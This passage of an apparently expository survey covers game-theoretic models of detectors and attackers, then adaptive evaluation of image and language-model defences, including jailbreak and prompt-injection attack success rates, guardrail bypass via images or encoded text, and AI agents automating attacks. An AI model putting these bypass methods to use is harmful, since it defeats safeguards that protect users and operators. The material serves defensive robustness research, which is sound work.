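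The proof starts from the fact that both payoffs depend on the defender's strategy only through the probability of flagging each behaviour. At equilibrium, the defender never flags a behaviour that attackers avoid but ordinary users don't, because flagging it would only cause false alarms. Attackers who choose at random between two behaviours must expect the same payoff from both, so the one with the higher reward must have the higher risk of detection. The risk therefore never falls as the reward rises, and a random choice of threshold can produce any such pattern. In the filter example, the theorem would rule out a filter that catches only weak spam. If false-alarm costs are additive, that filter has a cost of 3 and is worse than no filter against either kind of spam.

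Let $r_1 < r_2 < \dots$ be the possible rewards. Above a certain reward, and apart from adjustments at the two ends of the range, the defender uses the threshold $r_i$ with probability

$$\beta_i = \frac{r_i - r_{i-1}}{c_d},$$

and the attacker chooses a behaviour with reward $r_i$ with probability

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1-p}{p}\,\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\,P_N(r_i).$$

The defender's formula raises the expected cost of detection by exactly as much as the reward, so the attacker gains nothing by seeking a larger reward. The attacker's formula makes the benefit of flagging a behaviour equal to the cost of the false alarms. Attackers therefore copy ordinary users' behaviour, but only the part that brings the highest reward.

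In a numerical example from Dritsoula and colleagues, users access a protected target up to 100 times, and ordinary users do so 20 times on average. One user in five is an attacker, who gains 1 per access and loses 120 if detected. The defender loses 140 for each false alarm. The formulas give an equilibrium in which attackers make at least 23 accesses, and the defender uses each threshold from 24 to 100 with probability 1/120 and otherwise flags nobody. An attacker who makes 50 accesses is therefore detected with probability 27/120 and loses 27 on average. This leaves a payoff of 23, the same as for making 23 accesses with no risk of detection.

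The equilibrium detector flags about 0.5 per cent of ordinary users and 2 per cent of attackers. The total loss per attacker is about 25.5, including 2.5 from false alarms. With the best single threshold, which is 32, attackers make 31 accesses and the loss is about 32.7. Without a detector, they would make 100 accesses and the loss would be 100.

As in the filter example, the defender's loss from false alarms does not depend on the attack, so this game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. The defender's equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees the minimax value, even against an irrational attacker.

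Dritsoula and colleagues' model assumes that the attacker keeps the reward even when the defender detects the attack. They note that this excludes ordinary spam filtering, because spam that nobody sees earns nothing. The assumption fits fake news and malicious phone apps, which earn money before anyone removes them. The model also assumes that the penalty for being detected is the same for every attack, unlike a tax fine that depends on the amount hidden.

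### Attackers whose aims the defender does not know

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) removed both restrictions and added several types of attacker. The defender knows how common each type is, but not which type is behind a particular attack. A type-$i$ attacker gains $s_i(v)$ from an undetected attack $v$ and loses $d_i(v)$ if the defender detects it.

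Suppose the defender wants to hold each type $i$ to an expected gain of at most $G_i$. The lowest probability of flagging $v$ that achieves this is

$$\pi_G(v) = \max_i\, \max\left\{0,\; \frac{s_i(v) - G_i}{s_i(v) + d_i(v)}\right\}.$$

Roussillon and Loiseau proved that the minimax strategy always has this form, so the defender only has to find one number $G_i$ for each type. The defender implements the strategy by drawing a random threshold for each input, as in the two-class argument of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues.

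This model covers the filter example, in which blocked spam earns nothing. With one type of spammer and a limit of $G \ge 2$, the firm never needs to flag weak spam and flags strong spam with probability $1 - G/6$. Its loss is $G + (1 - G/6)$, which is lowest at $G = 2$. Limits below 2 would require flagging weak spam, which would add more to the loss than the lower limit removes. The firm therefore again uses the loose filter two times in three, for a loss of 8/3.

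Now suppose that some spammers are skilled enough to do damage 12 with strong spam. To limit their gain to 2 as well, the firm has to use the loose filter five times in six. Its loss is then $2 + 5/6$, or 2.83, whatever the share of spammers who are skilled. If the firm keeps using the loose filter two times in three, skilled spammers gain 4, and the firm's loss is $8/3$ plus twice the share of spammers who are skilled. Using the loose filter five times in six is therefore better for the firm when more than one spammer in twelve is skilled.

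Roussillon and Loiseau applied the method to 284,807 card payments, of which 0.172 per cent were fraudulent. They replaced the recorded frauds with a fraudster who responds to the detector and gains the payment's amount $A$ if it goes undetected, or nothing if it is blocked. Blocking a valid payment costs the bank a fraction $\ell$ of the amount. Under the formula, the detector flags a payment with probability $1 - G/A$, or never if $A$ is below $G$.

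There is thus no single detection rate. For $\ell = 0.006$, the bank flags payments of €700 about 90 per cent of the time, which limits the fraudster's expected gain to roughly €70 per attempt. For $\ell = 0.074$, it flags them only about 10 per cent of the time, and the limit is roughly €630. Because the detector looks only at the amount, it flags valid payments of the same size equally often, so a higher detection rate means more false alarms. Roussillon and Loiseau present this as an illustration, not as a detector ready for use.

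The defender can learn the limits $G_i$ from labelled examples without first estimating how ordinary payments are distributed. The probability of missing the exact optimum falls exponentially as the number of examples grows, though the theorem does not give the rate. The result does not depend on the number of features, whereas learning a separate probability for every possible input would be impractical, because even 30 yes-or-no features give more than a billion possible inputs.

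This method still requires the defender to know what each type gains from each attack. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues argue in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* that attackers and defenders do not share such information in practice. Their defender draws many possible sets of attacker payoffs and beliefs at random, computes the best attack for each, and uses the results to forecast what attackers will do. For each incoming message, the classifier then considers every original message that could have produced it and how likely an attacker is to have made that change. This approach uses what the defender knows and assumes no more, but it is a best response to a forecast, so the loss can exceed the minimax value if the forecast is wrong.

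### Deciding after many observations

Some detectors collect a long series of events before classifying their source. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) models a defender who receives $n$ independent observations and then decides once whether they came from an attacker. Observations from ordinary users follow a known distribution $p$. An attacker chooses a distribution $q$ from a permitted set $Q$ at a cost $c(q)$.

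The attacker's payoff is the probability of escaping detection minus $c(q)$. The defender's loss $e_n$ is the probability of missing an attack plus $\gamma$ times the probability of a false alarm. At equilibrium the defender can use a likelihood ratio test, which compares the probability of the observations under the attacker's mixture of distributions with their probability under $p$.

Let $q^*$ be the attacker's cheapest distribution. Under certain conditions, the loss at any equilibrium satisfies

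$$\lim_{n \to \infty} -\frac{1}{n}\log e_n = C(p, q^*), \qquad C(p, q^*) = -\min_{0 \le s \le 1} \log \sum_x p(x)^s\, q^*(x)^{1-s}.$$

$C$ is the Chernoff information, the rate at which the error probability falls in the ordinary problem of telling $p$ from $q^*$, where neither side adapts. With enough observations, the defender will almost certainly detect any permitted attack. A better disguise then gains the attacker almost nothing, so the attacker chooses a distribution close to the lowest-cost one.

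Yasodharan and Loiseau illustrate this with observations that are 0 or 1. Ordinary users produce 1s half the time. The attacker can produce them 70 to 90 per cent of the time, with the lowest cost at 80 per cent. The probability of error falls exponentially at a rate of about 0.054 per observation, so every 100 extra observations make errors roughly 200 times rarer.

The result requires that no permitted attack look more like ordinary use than like $q^*$. This example meets the condition because the test between 50 and 80 per cent has its boundary at about 66 per cent, and the attacker cannot go below 70.

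In a second example, the attacker may choose anything from 60 to 90 per cent, and 90 has the lowest cost. The boundary is then about 73 per cent, so an attacker who accepts a higher cost can get below it. The formula predicts that errors decay exponentially at a rate of 0.111 per observation, but the computed rate was about 0.032. This means 100 extra observations make errors about 25 times rarer, instead of more than 60,000 times. A defender who assumed the lowest-cost attack would greatly overestimate the detector's accuracy.

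### A forgery detector that is best against every attack

In some forgery problems, the defender does not need to anticipate the attack. *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (Barni and Tondi, 2013) considers an analyst who must decide whether a sequence of $n$ symbols came from a genuine source $X$, such as a particular camera. A forger alters a sequence from another source to make it pass as genuine, within a limit on the average change per symbol.

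The analysis rests on three restrictions. The analyst looks only at how often each symbol occurs and ignores the order. The probability of a false alarm must shrink exponentially with the sequence length $n$, staying at or below $2^{-\lambda n}$ for some fixed $\lambda$. Subject to that limit, the analyst tries to miss as few forgeries as possible, measured only by the exponential rate at which the probability of a miss falls.

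Let $P$ be the observed frequencies and $P_X$ the probabilities of the genuine source. The Kullback-Leibler divergence

$$\mathcal{D}(P \| P_X) = \sum_a P(a) \log_2 \frac{P(a)}{P_X(a)}$$

measures how unusual $P$ is for that source, which produces those frequencies with probability of about $2^{-n\mathcal{D}}$. If the analyst knows $P_X$, the best detector accepts a sequence as genuine when

$$\mathcal{D}(P \| P_X) < \lambda - k\,\frac{\log_2(n+1)}{n},$$

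where $k$ is the number of different symbols. The last term disappears as $n$ grows.

This detector is best because it rejects every set of frequencies that any permitted detector could reject. No permitted detector can reject a set whose divergence is clearly below $\lambda$, since that alone would break the limit on false alarms. There are at most $(n+1)^k$ possible sets, so rejecting all those with divergence above $\lambda$, rather than just one, multiplies the false-alarm probability by at most that number, which does not change its exponential rate. The detector is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it catches at least as many forgeries as any other permitted detector, whatever the forger does.

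Suppose the genuine source produces 0s and 1s equally often, the forger's source produces 80 per cent 1s, and $\lambda = 0.1$. For very long sequences, the best detector accepts any sequence with between 31.6 and 68.4 per cent 1s. A forger who can change 10 per cent of the symbols can reduce the share of 1s only to 70 per cent, so the detector still catches the forgery. Changing 12 per cent reduces the share to 68 per cent, and the detector accepts the sequence.

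Considering the forger's response does not change which detector the analyst would choose. It is still necessary for measuring the error, because the detector would appear to miss almost no forgeries if it were tested on unaltered ones.

This would not work for short sequences. An analyst who knew that forgeries always have too many 1s would do better to accept sequences with too few and use the whole allowance of false alarms on sequences with too many. That at most doubles the allowance for those sequences, which can matter when the sequence is short but does not affect the exponential rate. The sequence must also be long enough for the correction term to be smaller than $\lambda$. With two symbols and 100 observations the term is 0.133, which is more than $\lambda$, so the rule would reject everything.

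Even with a limit on false alarms, the best choice of filter can depend on the spammers. In the filter example, suppose the firm may spend at most 1 on false alarms and otherwise counts only damage. If it must pick one filter, the loose one is at least as good as none against either kind of spam. If it may randomise, it could also use the strict filter one time in four. This cuts the damage from weak spam from 2 to 1.5 but raises the damage from strong spam from 0 to 4.5, so neither option is best against both. Long sequences remove this conflict because rejecting one unusual pattern leaves room within the limit to reject all the others.

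An analyst who knows the genuine source only from a training sequence still has a dominant detector, which compares the frequencies in the training sequence and the sequence under test with those in both combined. But Barni and Tondi proved that the analyst's limited knowledge helps the forger, because some forgeries that an analyst with full knowledge could reliably detect are no longer detectable. If the training sequence is very short compared with the one under test, the detector ends up accepting everything.

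### Forgers who also alter genuine material

A forger may also want to cause false alarms, for example by removing a camera's traces from a genuine photo. Intruders can similarly flood a detector with harmless traffic that sets off alarms. In *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018) let the attacker change genuine sequences by up to $\Delta_0$ per symbol and forged ones by up to $\Delta_1$.

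If the defender requires the false-alarm limit to hold under the worst permitted attack, a dominant detector still exists. It accepts a sequence if some sequence within $\Delta_0$ of it would look genuine enough. The defender again does not need to know the forger's source.

The attacker also has a dominant strategy, which is to choose at random. The detector uses only symbol frequencies, so an attack's effect depends only on how many symbols of each kind the attacker changes into each other kind. The attacker picks a permitted combination of these changes at random, then picks the positions at random. For a sequence of $n$ symbols of two kinds, there are at most $(n+1)^2$ combinations, so the attacker picks the most damaging one with probability at least $1/(n+1)^2$. This factor does not affect the exponential rate, but it can matter a great deal in practice, since it is about one in a million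 for 1,000 symbols. An attacker who knows the detector should therefore choose the most damaging change directly.

In the Bayesian version, the defender has no fixed limit on false alarms and minimises

$$P_{\text{miss}} + e^{an} P_{\text{false alarm}},$$

where $a$ sets the weight on false alarms. Random choice is still a dominant attack, but the defender no longer has a dominant detector. The best balance between the two errors depends on how the attack changes both genuine and forged sequences, so a different attack may call for a different detector. The limit had settled that balance in advance.

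The defender can still predict that a rational attacker will use the dominant attack, and choose the best response to it. This gives an equilibrium without a cycle, but a weaker one than before, because the defender now has to know the forger's source as well as the genuine one and relies on the attacker behaving as predicted.

Whichever version the defender uses, whether reliable detection is possible depends on the Wasserstein distance between the two sources, measured here as the average change per symbol. If the measure of change is a proper distance, the defender can make both errors shrink exponentially only when the sources are more than $\Delta_0 + \Delta_1$ apart. The sources with 50 and 80 per cent 1s are 0.3 apart. An attacker who can change 10 per cent of the symbols in genuine sequences and 20 per cent in forged ones can give both 60 per cent 1s, and no detector that uses only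 frequencies can then reliably tell them apart.

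## Testing a finished defence with adaptive attacks

The card-payment and forgery games have exact solutions because all the attacker's options can be listed. Nobody can list every possible attack on a large neural network, or on a chatbot that accepts any text, so people testing defences for these systems have to search for damaging attacks and report the worst one they find.

### How the search works

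Let $u$ be the finished defence and $f(u, v)$ its error rate under attack $v$. The error rate gives a search little guidance, because an attack that nearly works scores no better than a hopeless one. The tester therefore chooses a second objective, $L(u, v)$, that rewards partial progress, such as a falling score for the correct label. The search then improves $v$ step by step until the budget runs out. If it ends at $\hat{v}$, then

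$$f(u, \hat{v}) \;\le\; \max_v f(u, v),$$

so the measured error is a lower bound on the worst-case error. It can be far too low if $L$ rewards changes that never cause a mistake, or if the search gets stuck or stops too soon.

Tramèr and colleagues describe how they try to close this gap. They read the defence's paper and source code and list reasons the defence might fail. They then choose an objective that targets the suspected weakness, run an optimiser, and use what they learn from each failed attempt to revise the objective or the optimiser.

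### Image defences that failed stronger tests

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few values before the image is classified. A tiny change then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The attack fails, which makes the classifier look robust even though it may be as easy to fool as before.

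In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that several published defences owed their good scores to obscuring the gradients that attacks use. They left each defence unchanged, but computed the gradient as if the step that obscured it were smooth. If the defence used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many draws. Most of the defences they examined then failed, fully or in part.

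According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no new defences were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. But the same researchers examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Most were no more robust than an ordinary baseline model.

A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some attacks did not target every part of the defence, or included so many terms that the objective was hard to optimise. Others used an objective that an attack could maximise without fooling the classifier. Some relied on gradients when a search using only the classifier's scores or predicted labels would have worked better. For example, the defence k-Winners Take All keeps the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A small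 change to the image can change which values are kept, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby.

Several defences also included adversarial training, which their designers expected to add protection. If the attack used in training was weak, the combination could be less robust than adversarial training alone.

The successful attacks used only known tools and were simpler than the ones that had failed. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed image defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

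### A dummy class that misleads standard attacks

A defence can still benefit from a badly chosen attack objective. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a classifier with $K$ ordinary labels and a dummy label for each. Training steers altered pictures of cats towards "dummy cat", which the program reports as "cat".

Let $z_i$ be the score for label $i$, let $y$ be the true label and let $y + K$ be its dummy. A standard attack tries to make

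$$z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i$$

negative. But the program gives a wrong answer only if

$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i$$

is negative. Suppose an attack leaves "cat" with a score of 2, "dummy cat" with 5 and "dog", the best of the rest, with 4. The first quantity is $-3$, so the attack has reached its objective. The second is $+1$, and the program still reports a cat.

Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that lowers the scores of both the true label and its dummy label. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel changed by at most 8/255, one leading defence of this kind had a measured accuracy of 58.61 per cent under AutoAttack and 29.52 per cent under the new attack. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 35.60 per cent after 100 steps of the new attack and 26.42 per cent after a 1,000-step version that also aimed at particular wrong labels. The accuracy measured with the new attack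 therefore still depends on how hard the tester searches.

### Twelve language-model defences

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get forbidden material out of a language model. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for the user. Papers proposing defences against these attacks often reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against a fixed list of old attacks or a limited generic search.

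In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve such defences with four families of attack. The first uses gradients. The second trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write prompts that score well. The third keeps a pool of prompts and has a language model rewrite them. In the fourth, people wrote the attacks, in an online competition with over 500 participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

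| Kind of defence | Success rate of automated attacks (%) |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: over 95; RPO: 98 |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100; StruQ: 100; MetaSecAlign: 96 |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: over 90; PIGuard: 71 |
| Secret test that the attacker cannot see | MELON: 95; Data Sentinel: over 80 |

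The rows cannot be ranked because their benchmarks differ. The figure for Data Sentinel is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task. Results for the same defence still show a clear contrast with static tests. Fixed attacks had succeeded 2 per cent of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1 per cent of the time against the first two prompting defences.

Data Sentinel's designers trained it with a min-max objective, but it still failed, which shows that such training guarantees little when the attacks used in training are too weak. The search succeeded against MELON 76 per cent of the time when the attackers knew nothing about the defence and 95 per cent of the time when they had full knowledge of it.

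On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the human participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent. The human figure pools everyone's efforts, so it is not the success rate of a typical participant.

### Static and adaptive scores in 2026

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested eleven defences against both kinds of attack. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does tasks such as banking and travel booking, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The adaptive attacks came from *AutoDojo* (2026), a program that repeatedly rewrites an injection in response to the defended agent's behaviour. The table shows some of the results in per cent, with the higher of the two success rates in the last column.

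| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 59.6 | 52.5 | 59.6 |
| PromptLocate | 60.5 | 43.8 | 21.0 | 43.8 |
| DataFilter | 64.2 | 12.8 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| PIGuard | 44.5 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| CAD | 57.6 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Progent | 62.0 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| DRIFT | 49.1 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

PIGuard ties for first place in the static test with CAD, the detector that Liu and colleagues designed, but it is well behind CAD, Progent and DRIFT under adaptive attack.

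For six of the eleven defences, however, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. A true best response can't do worse, because an adaptive attacker can also send the old text unchanged. *AutoDojo* prevents this by requiring new wording every time, and its subtler wording works less well on agents that readily obey blunt commands. The last column is therefore the better estimate of each defence's worst case, but it is still a lower bound.

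A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent does very little. On a harder benchmark, adaptive attacks succeeded 13.2 per cent of the time against an agent protected by the detector ProtectAI, but the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compares seven defences on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. On average, the strongest static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8 per cent of the time. Some of this difference may reflect the choice of cases, because the static tests used 420 cases and the adaptive tests used only 40, all from a vulnerable subset. The paper's own defence, which trains the agent to check each action against the user's request, kept the success rate of all six adaptive attacks below 10 per cent.

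The difference was much larger for web-browsing agents. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 tasks each. They started each task with a known injection, most of which came from live websites, and rewrote it after each failure in response to the agent's behaviour, making up to 64 attempts per task. The original injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. With rewriting, success rates ranged from 30.66 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95.41 per cent for Kimi K2. Part of the increase may come from repeated attempts rather than rewriting, because the original injections were tried only once per task.

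The attacker's goal mattered too. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.57 per cent of the time when the goal was to change its answer, but only 7.90 per cent when the goal was to make it change something in an application. Models also often followed injections they could recognise: in 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection, it flagged the injection when asked separately whether the page contained one.

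### What the guardrail was allowed to read

A guardrail is a separate program that screens what goes into or comes out of a model. A harmful request can fail because the guardrail blocks it or because the model refuses it. If a test measures only how many harmful answers get through, the model's refusals count as successes for the guardrail.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (August 2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the two separately. They tested one text guardrail in front of two models, with 100 harmful requests per setting. In two of the settings, the attacker encoded the requests to disguise them.

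| What the guardrail read | Requests it blocked | Requests the model refused | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The encoded text that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before encoding | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The guardrail never receives images, so an attacker can bypass it by putting the request in one. It blocked none of the requests in images, harmful or harmless. A guardrail that could read images blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests, whether they came as text or as images.

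Only the tester can create the last situation, in which the guardrail reads the original request. A real defender sees what the attacker sent, and a defender who could read the original request would already have defeated the disguise. Attacks succeeded 1 per cent of the time in this situation, compared with 25 to 48 per cent when the guardrail read the encoded text. For a different defence, which rechecks the model's answers, the largest measured benefit fell from 63 percentage points to a statistically insignificant 3 when the defence read only what the attacker had sent.

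Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to test software that stores the request in a single field and uses that field for every stage of the defence. Researchers who reuse the software without changing it can therefore repeat the error without noticing.

### AI systems that write the attacks

AI systems can now do much of the analysis needed to adapt an attack to a particular defence. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence needed its own analysis.

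For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code for 75 implementations of image defences and asked them to write programs that break them. Fifty-one of the implementations came from research projects and 24 were exercises from a teaching course. In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21 per cent of the research defences. In the final version, a group of agents together broke 37 per cent of the research defences and 87 per cent of the exercises.

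In *Claudini* (2026), the agents wrote general attack algorithms instead of attacking one defence at a time. They started from more than 30 published methods and tested each new version with a fixed amount of computing. Against an OpenAI safety filter, the best published method succeeded on 48 per cent of 40 dangerous requests and the best new one on 80 per cent. Against a 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 82 to 100 per cent, even though the agents had developed the algorithm on other models. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning existing ideas. The paper proposes that defences should at least be tested against this kind of automated search.

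Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used sixteen agents that shared notes and could make a total of 320 attempts per scenario. They tested models from Google and other developers in 100 scenarios. The attacker's goal was a harmless but irrelevant action, so that a model could not pass just by recognising the action as dangerous.

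Three weaker Gemini models, used as attackers, never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. Recent Gemini models had scored below 1 per cent on attacks that people wrote for a public competition, so that result did not predict how well they would resist a stronger attacker. Google DeepMind switched off its safety classifiers and other external protections for the test, so these figures apply only to the models, not to the products built on them.

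Developers run similar searches on their own models. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an automated test that uses the strongest possible attacks, because weak ones show little about how vulnerable a system is. For the earlier Gemini 2.0, SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate in 16 of 24 cases. OpenAI trained a model to attack its other models and used it to harden GPT-5.6. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), this attacker has had less training on images, long conversations and requests for forbidden content, so it may be more likely to miss weaknesses there.

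### What success and failure prove

A successful attack proves that the defence can fail under the stated threat model, and others can rerun the attack to check the result. If an attack fails, it shows only that one search, with a particular objective and budget, did not break the defence. Nasr and colleagues conclude that experiments can never prove a defence robust. The strongest evidence an experiment can give is that a determined tester tried to break the defence and failed.

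*RAISED* (2026) gives an example of a failed attack that provides almost no information about a defence's robustness. The researchers ran an automated attack on their defence, but in most configurations it never received any reward, so it had no feedback about which attempts were better. They did not count this as evidence of robustness and claimed protection only against static attacks.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents (2026)* tested Progent, which controls an agent's actions from outside the model. The standard attack succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time and an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, and it most likely did worse because the template was weak. The paper describes its comparison with defences inside the model as suggestive, not conclusive.

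A large number of failed attacks is weaker evidence of security than it may seem. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker tried to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent random draws from a population of attacks, we could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 5,000 of that population would succeed. But an attacker doesn't choose attacks at random and may need only one that works.

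As with the spam filters, neither outcome measures the best possible defence. Breaking twelve language-model defences does not prove that a thirteenth must fail.

### Attackers with limited budgets

Real attackers have limited time and money, so a defence that fails only after an enormous search may still be useful. Nasr and colleagues ignore such limits because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept defences that rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but not ones that a cluster of graphics processors can overcome in a day. They also concede that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers.

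An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's budget and what information the attacker had. Budgets vary widely between tests. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows the attacker 10 rounds, Chen and colleagues allow 64 attempts, and Kurakin and colleagues allow 320. In *RATION* (2026), the attacker gets up to 200 runs per task, a description of the defence and a record of each run.

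The results of Kurakin and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a partial defence can raise an attacker's costs. Suppose an attacker using Gemini 4 Argon gives up on a scenario after 150 attempts. Against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, the attacker succeeds in 97 of 100 scenarios, so a success takes at most 155 attempts on average. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the attacker succeeds in only 13, and the 87 failures alone take 13,050 attempts, or about 1,000 per success. At 10 cents per attempt, a success would cost at most $16 against the older model and at least $100 against the newer one. The difference would deter an attacker who hopes to steal $50, but not one who hopes to steal $10,000.

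This calculation treats every scenario as a fresh start, but an attacker who learns from earlier successes can do much better. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65 scenarios when it started each one without notes on past successes, and in 95 when it could add to its notes between scenarios. In the 10-round test of web agents, the attacker cannot carry information from one page to another, so the test may understate what a persistent attacker could do.

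### Certified robustness

A certificate replaces the search with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the classifier's answer. The linear filter from the first section, which flags a message when $\sum_i x(i)w(i)$ exceeds a threshold $T$, is the simplest case. If the attacker can change each feature by at most $\epsilon$, the sum can fall by at most

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w(i)|.$$

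With weights of 2, $-1$ and 0.5 and a limit of 0.2, the attacker can lower a message's score by at most 0.7. The filter will therefore catch any message that starts more than 0.7 above the threshold, whatever the attacker does within the limit.

Neural networks are harder to analyse, but randomised smoothing makes a similar calculation possible. Suppose a classifier gives the same answer for a share $p > 1/2$ of noisy copies of an image, where the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then no change with a Euclidean length below

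$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The worst case is a flat boundary. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and 84 per cent of the copies fall on one side of it, the image is about one standard deviation from the boundary, so a change shorter than 0.5 cannot push the share below half. The defender has to estimate $p$ from a sample, so in practice the certificate holds with high confidence and not with certainty.

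Attacks give a lower bound on the adversarial risk, and certificates give an upper bound. Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 30 of 100 images, and certificates guarantee the correct answer on 55 others. The worst-case error is then between 30 and 45 per cent, because the remaining 15 images are in doubt. The minimax value for the same images is also at most 45 per cent, but another defence might do much better.

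Like the bounds on adversarial risk, a certificate covers only the input changes that its threat model allows, which makes it hard to certify a language model that accepts any text. It is easier to guarantee simple rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model. If a program deletes every reply that contains a password, no prompt can extract that exact string, although a reply that spells it differently could still get through.

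## What happens when both sides keep retraining

When an attack breaks a defence, the defender can retrain the defence on that attack and redeploy it. The attacker then looks for a way past the new version. Many rounds can produce a strong defence, but taking turns does not by itself lead to the minimax defence, because each side prepares for the other's last move instead of the next one.

### Why taking turns can fail

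The firm without filter C has this problem. Filter B is its best single choice, but when spammers respond with disguise, the firm switches to A and exposes itself to a loss of 60 per cent instead of 45.

A longer memory helps. Suppose the firm always picks the filter that would have done best against all past spam, and spammers pick the style that would have done best against all past filters. In the long run the firm uses A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, the same shares as in its best random mixture. That mixture guarantees an average loss of at most 41.7 per cent, but the guarantee applies only to the mixture. On any given day the firm is using either A or B, and spammers who know which one can cause a loss of 60 or 45 per cent.

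Neural networks learn in small gradient steps, which can also go wrong. In the earlier product example from the Waterloo slides, the loss is $uv$ and the solution is $u = v = 0$. If the two sides start at $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, a distance of 1 from the solution, and take 100 simultaneous steps of size 0.1, they end up 1.64 away.

This loss is convex for the defender and concave for the attacker, which is the easy case. *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* (2022) cites several earlier results in which training with equal step sizes cycles or diverges even in this case, and notes that unequal step sizes help. Averaging the settings over all the steps also gives a provable guarantee in the easy case. But the proof needs convexity, as *STAY-ON-the-Ridge* (2022) points out, and neural network losses are not convex.

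More encouragingly, *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) proved that, under idealised settings and apart from degenerate cases, the points where gradient training can stably settle are exactly the local minimax points. At such a point, no small change to the defence helps the defender once the attacker has adjusted to that change, though a very different defence might still be better.

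### Eighty rounds on handwritten digits

Hamm and Mehra ran the cycle on MNIST. Their attacker used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the full budget $\eta$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$z(x) = x + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(g(x), y)\big).$$

In each round, the defender retrained the classifier on an equal mix of original images and images altered by the latest attack. The attacker then reran the method on the new classifier. The table gives error rates in per cent at a budget of 0.2, which is a tenth of the brightness range because pixel values ran from $-1$ to 1.

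| Classifier | No attack | First attack | Second attack | Method rerun on this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.6 | 93.3 | 21.5 | 93.3 |
| After 1 round | 0.9 | 1.1 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.8 | 90.4 | 1.0 | 84.0 |
| After 80 rounds | 0.7 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 13.1 |

After one round of retraining, the defence seems almost perfect against the attack it trained on, with an error of 1.1 per cent. Rerunning the same attack method on the new classifier raises the error to 81.6 per cent. A second round fixes that weakness, but the first attack works again, causing an error of 90.4 per cent.

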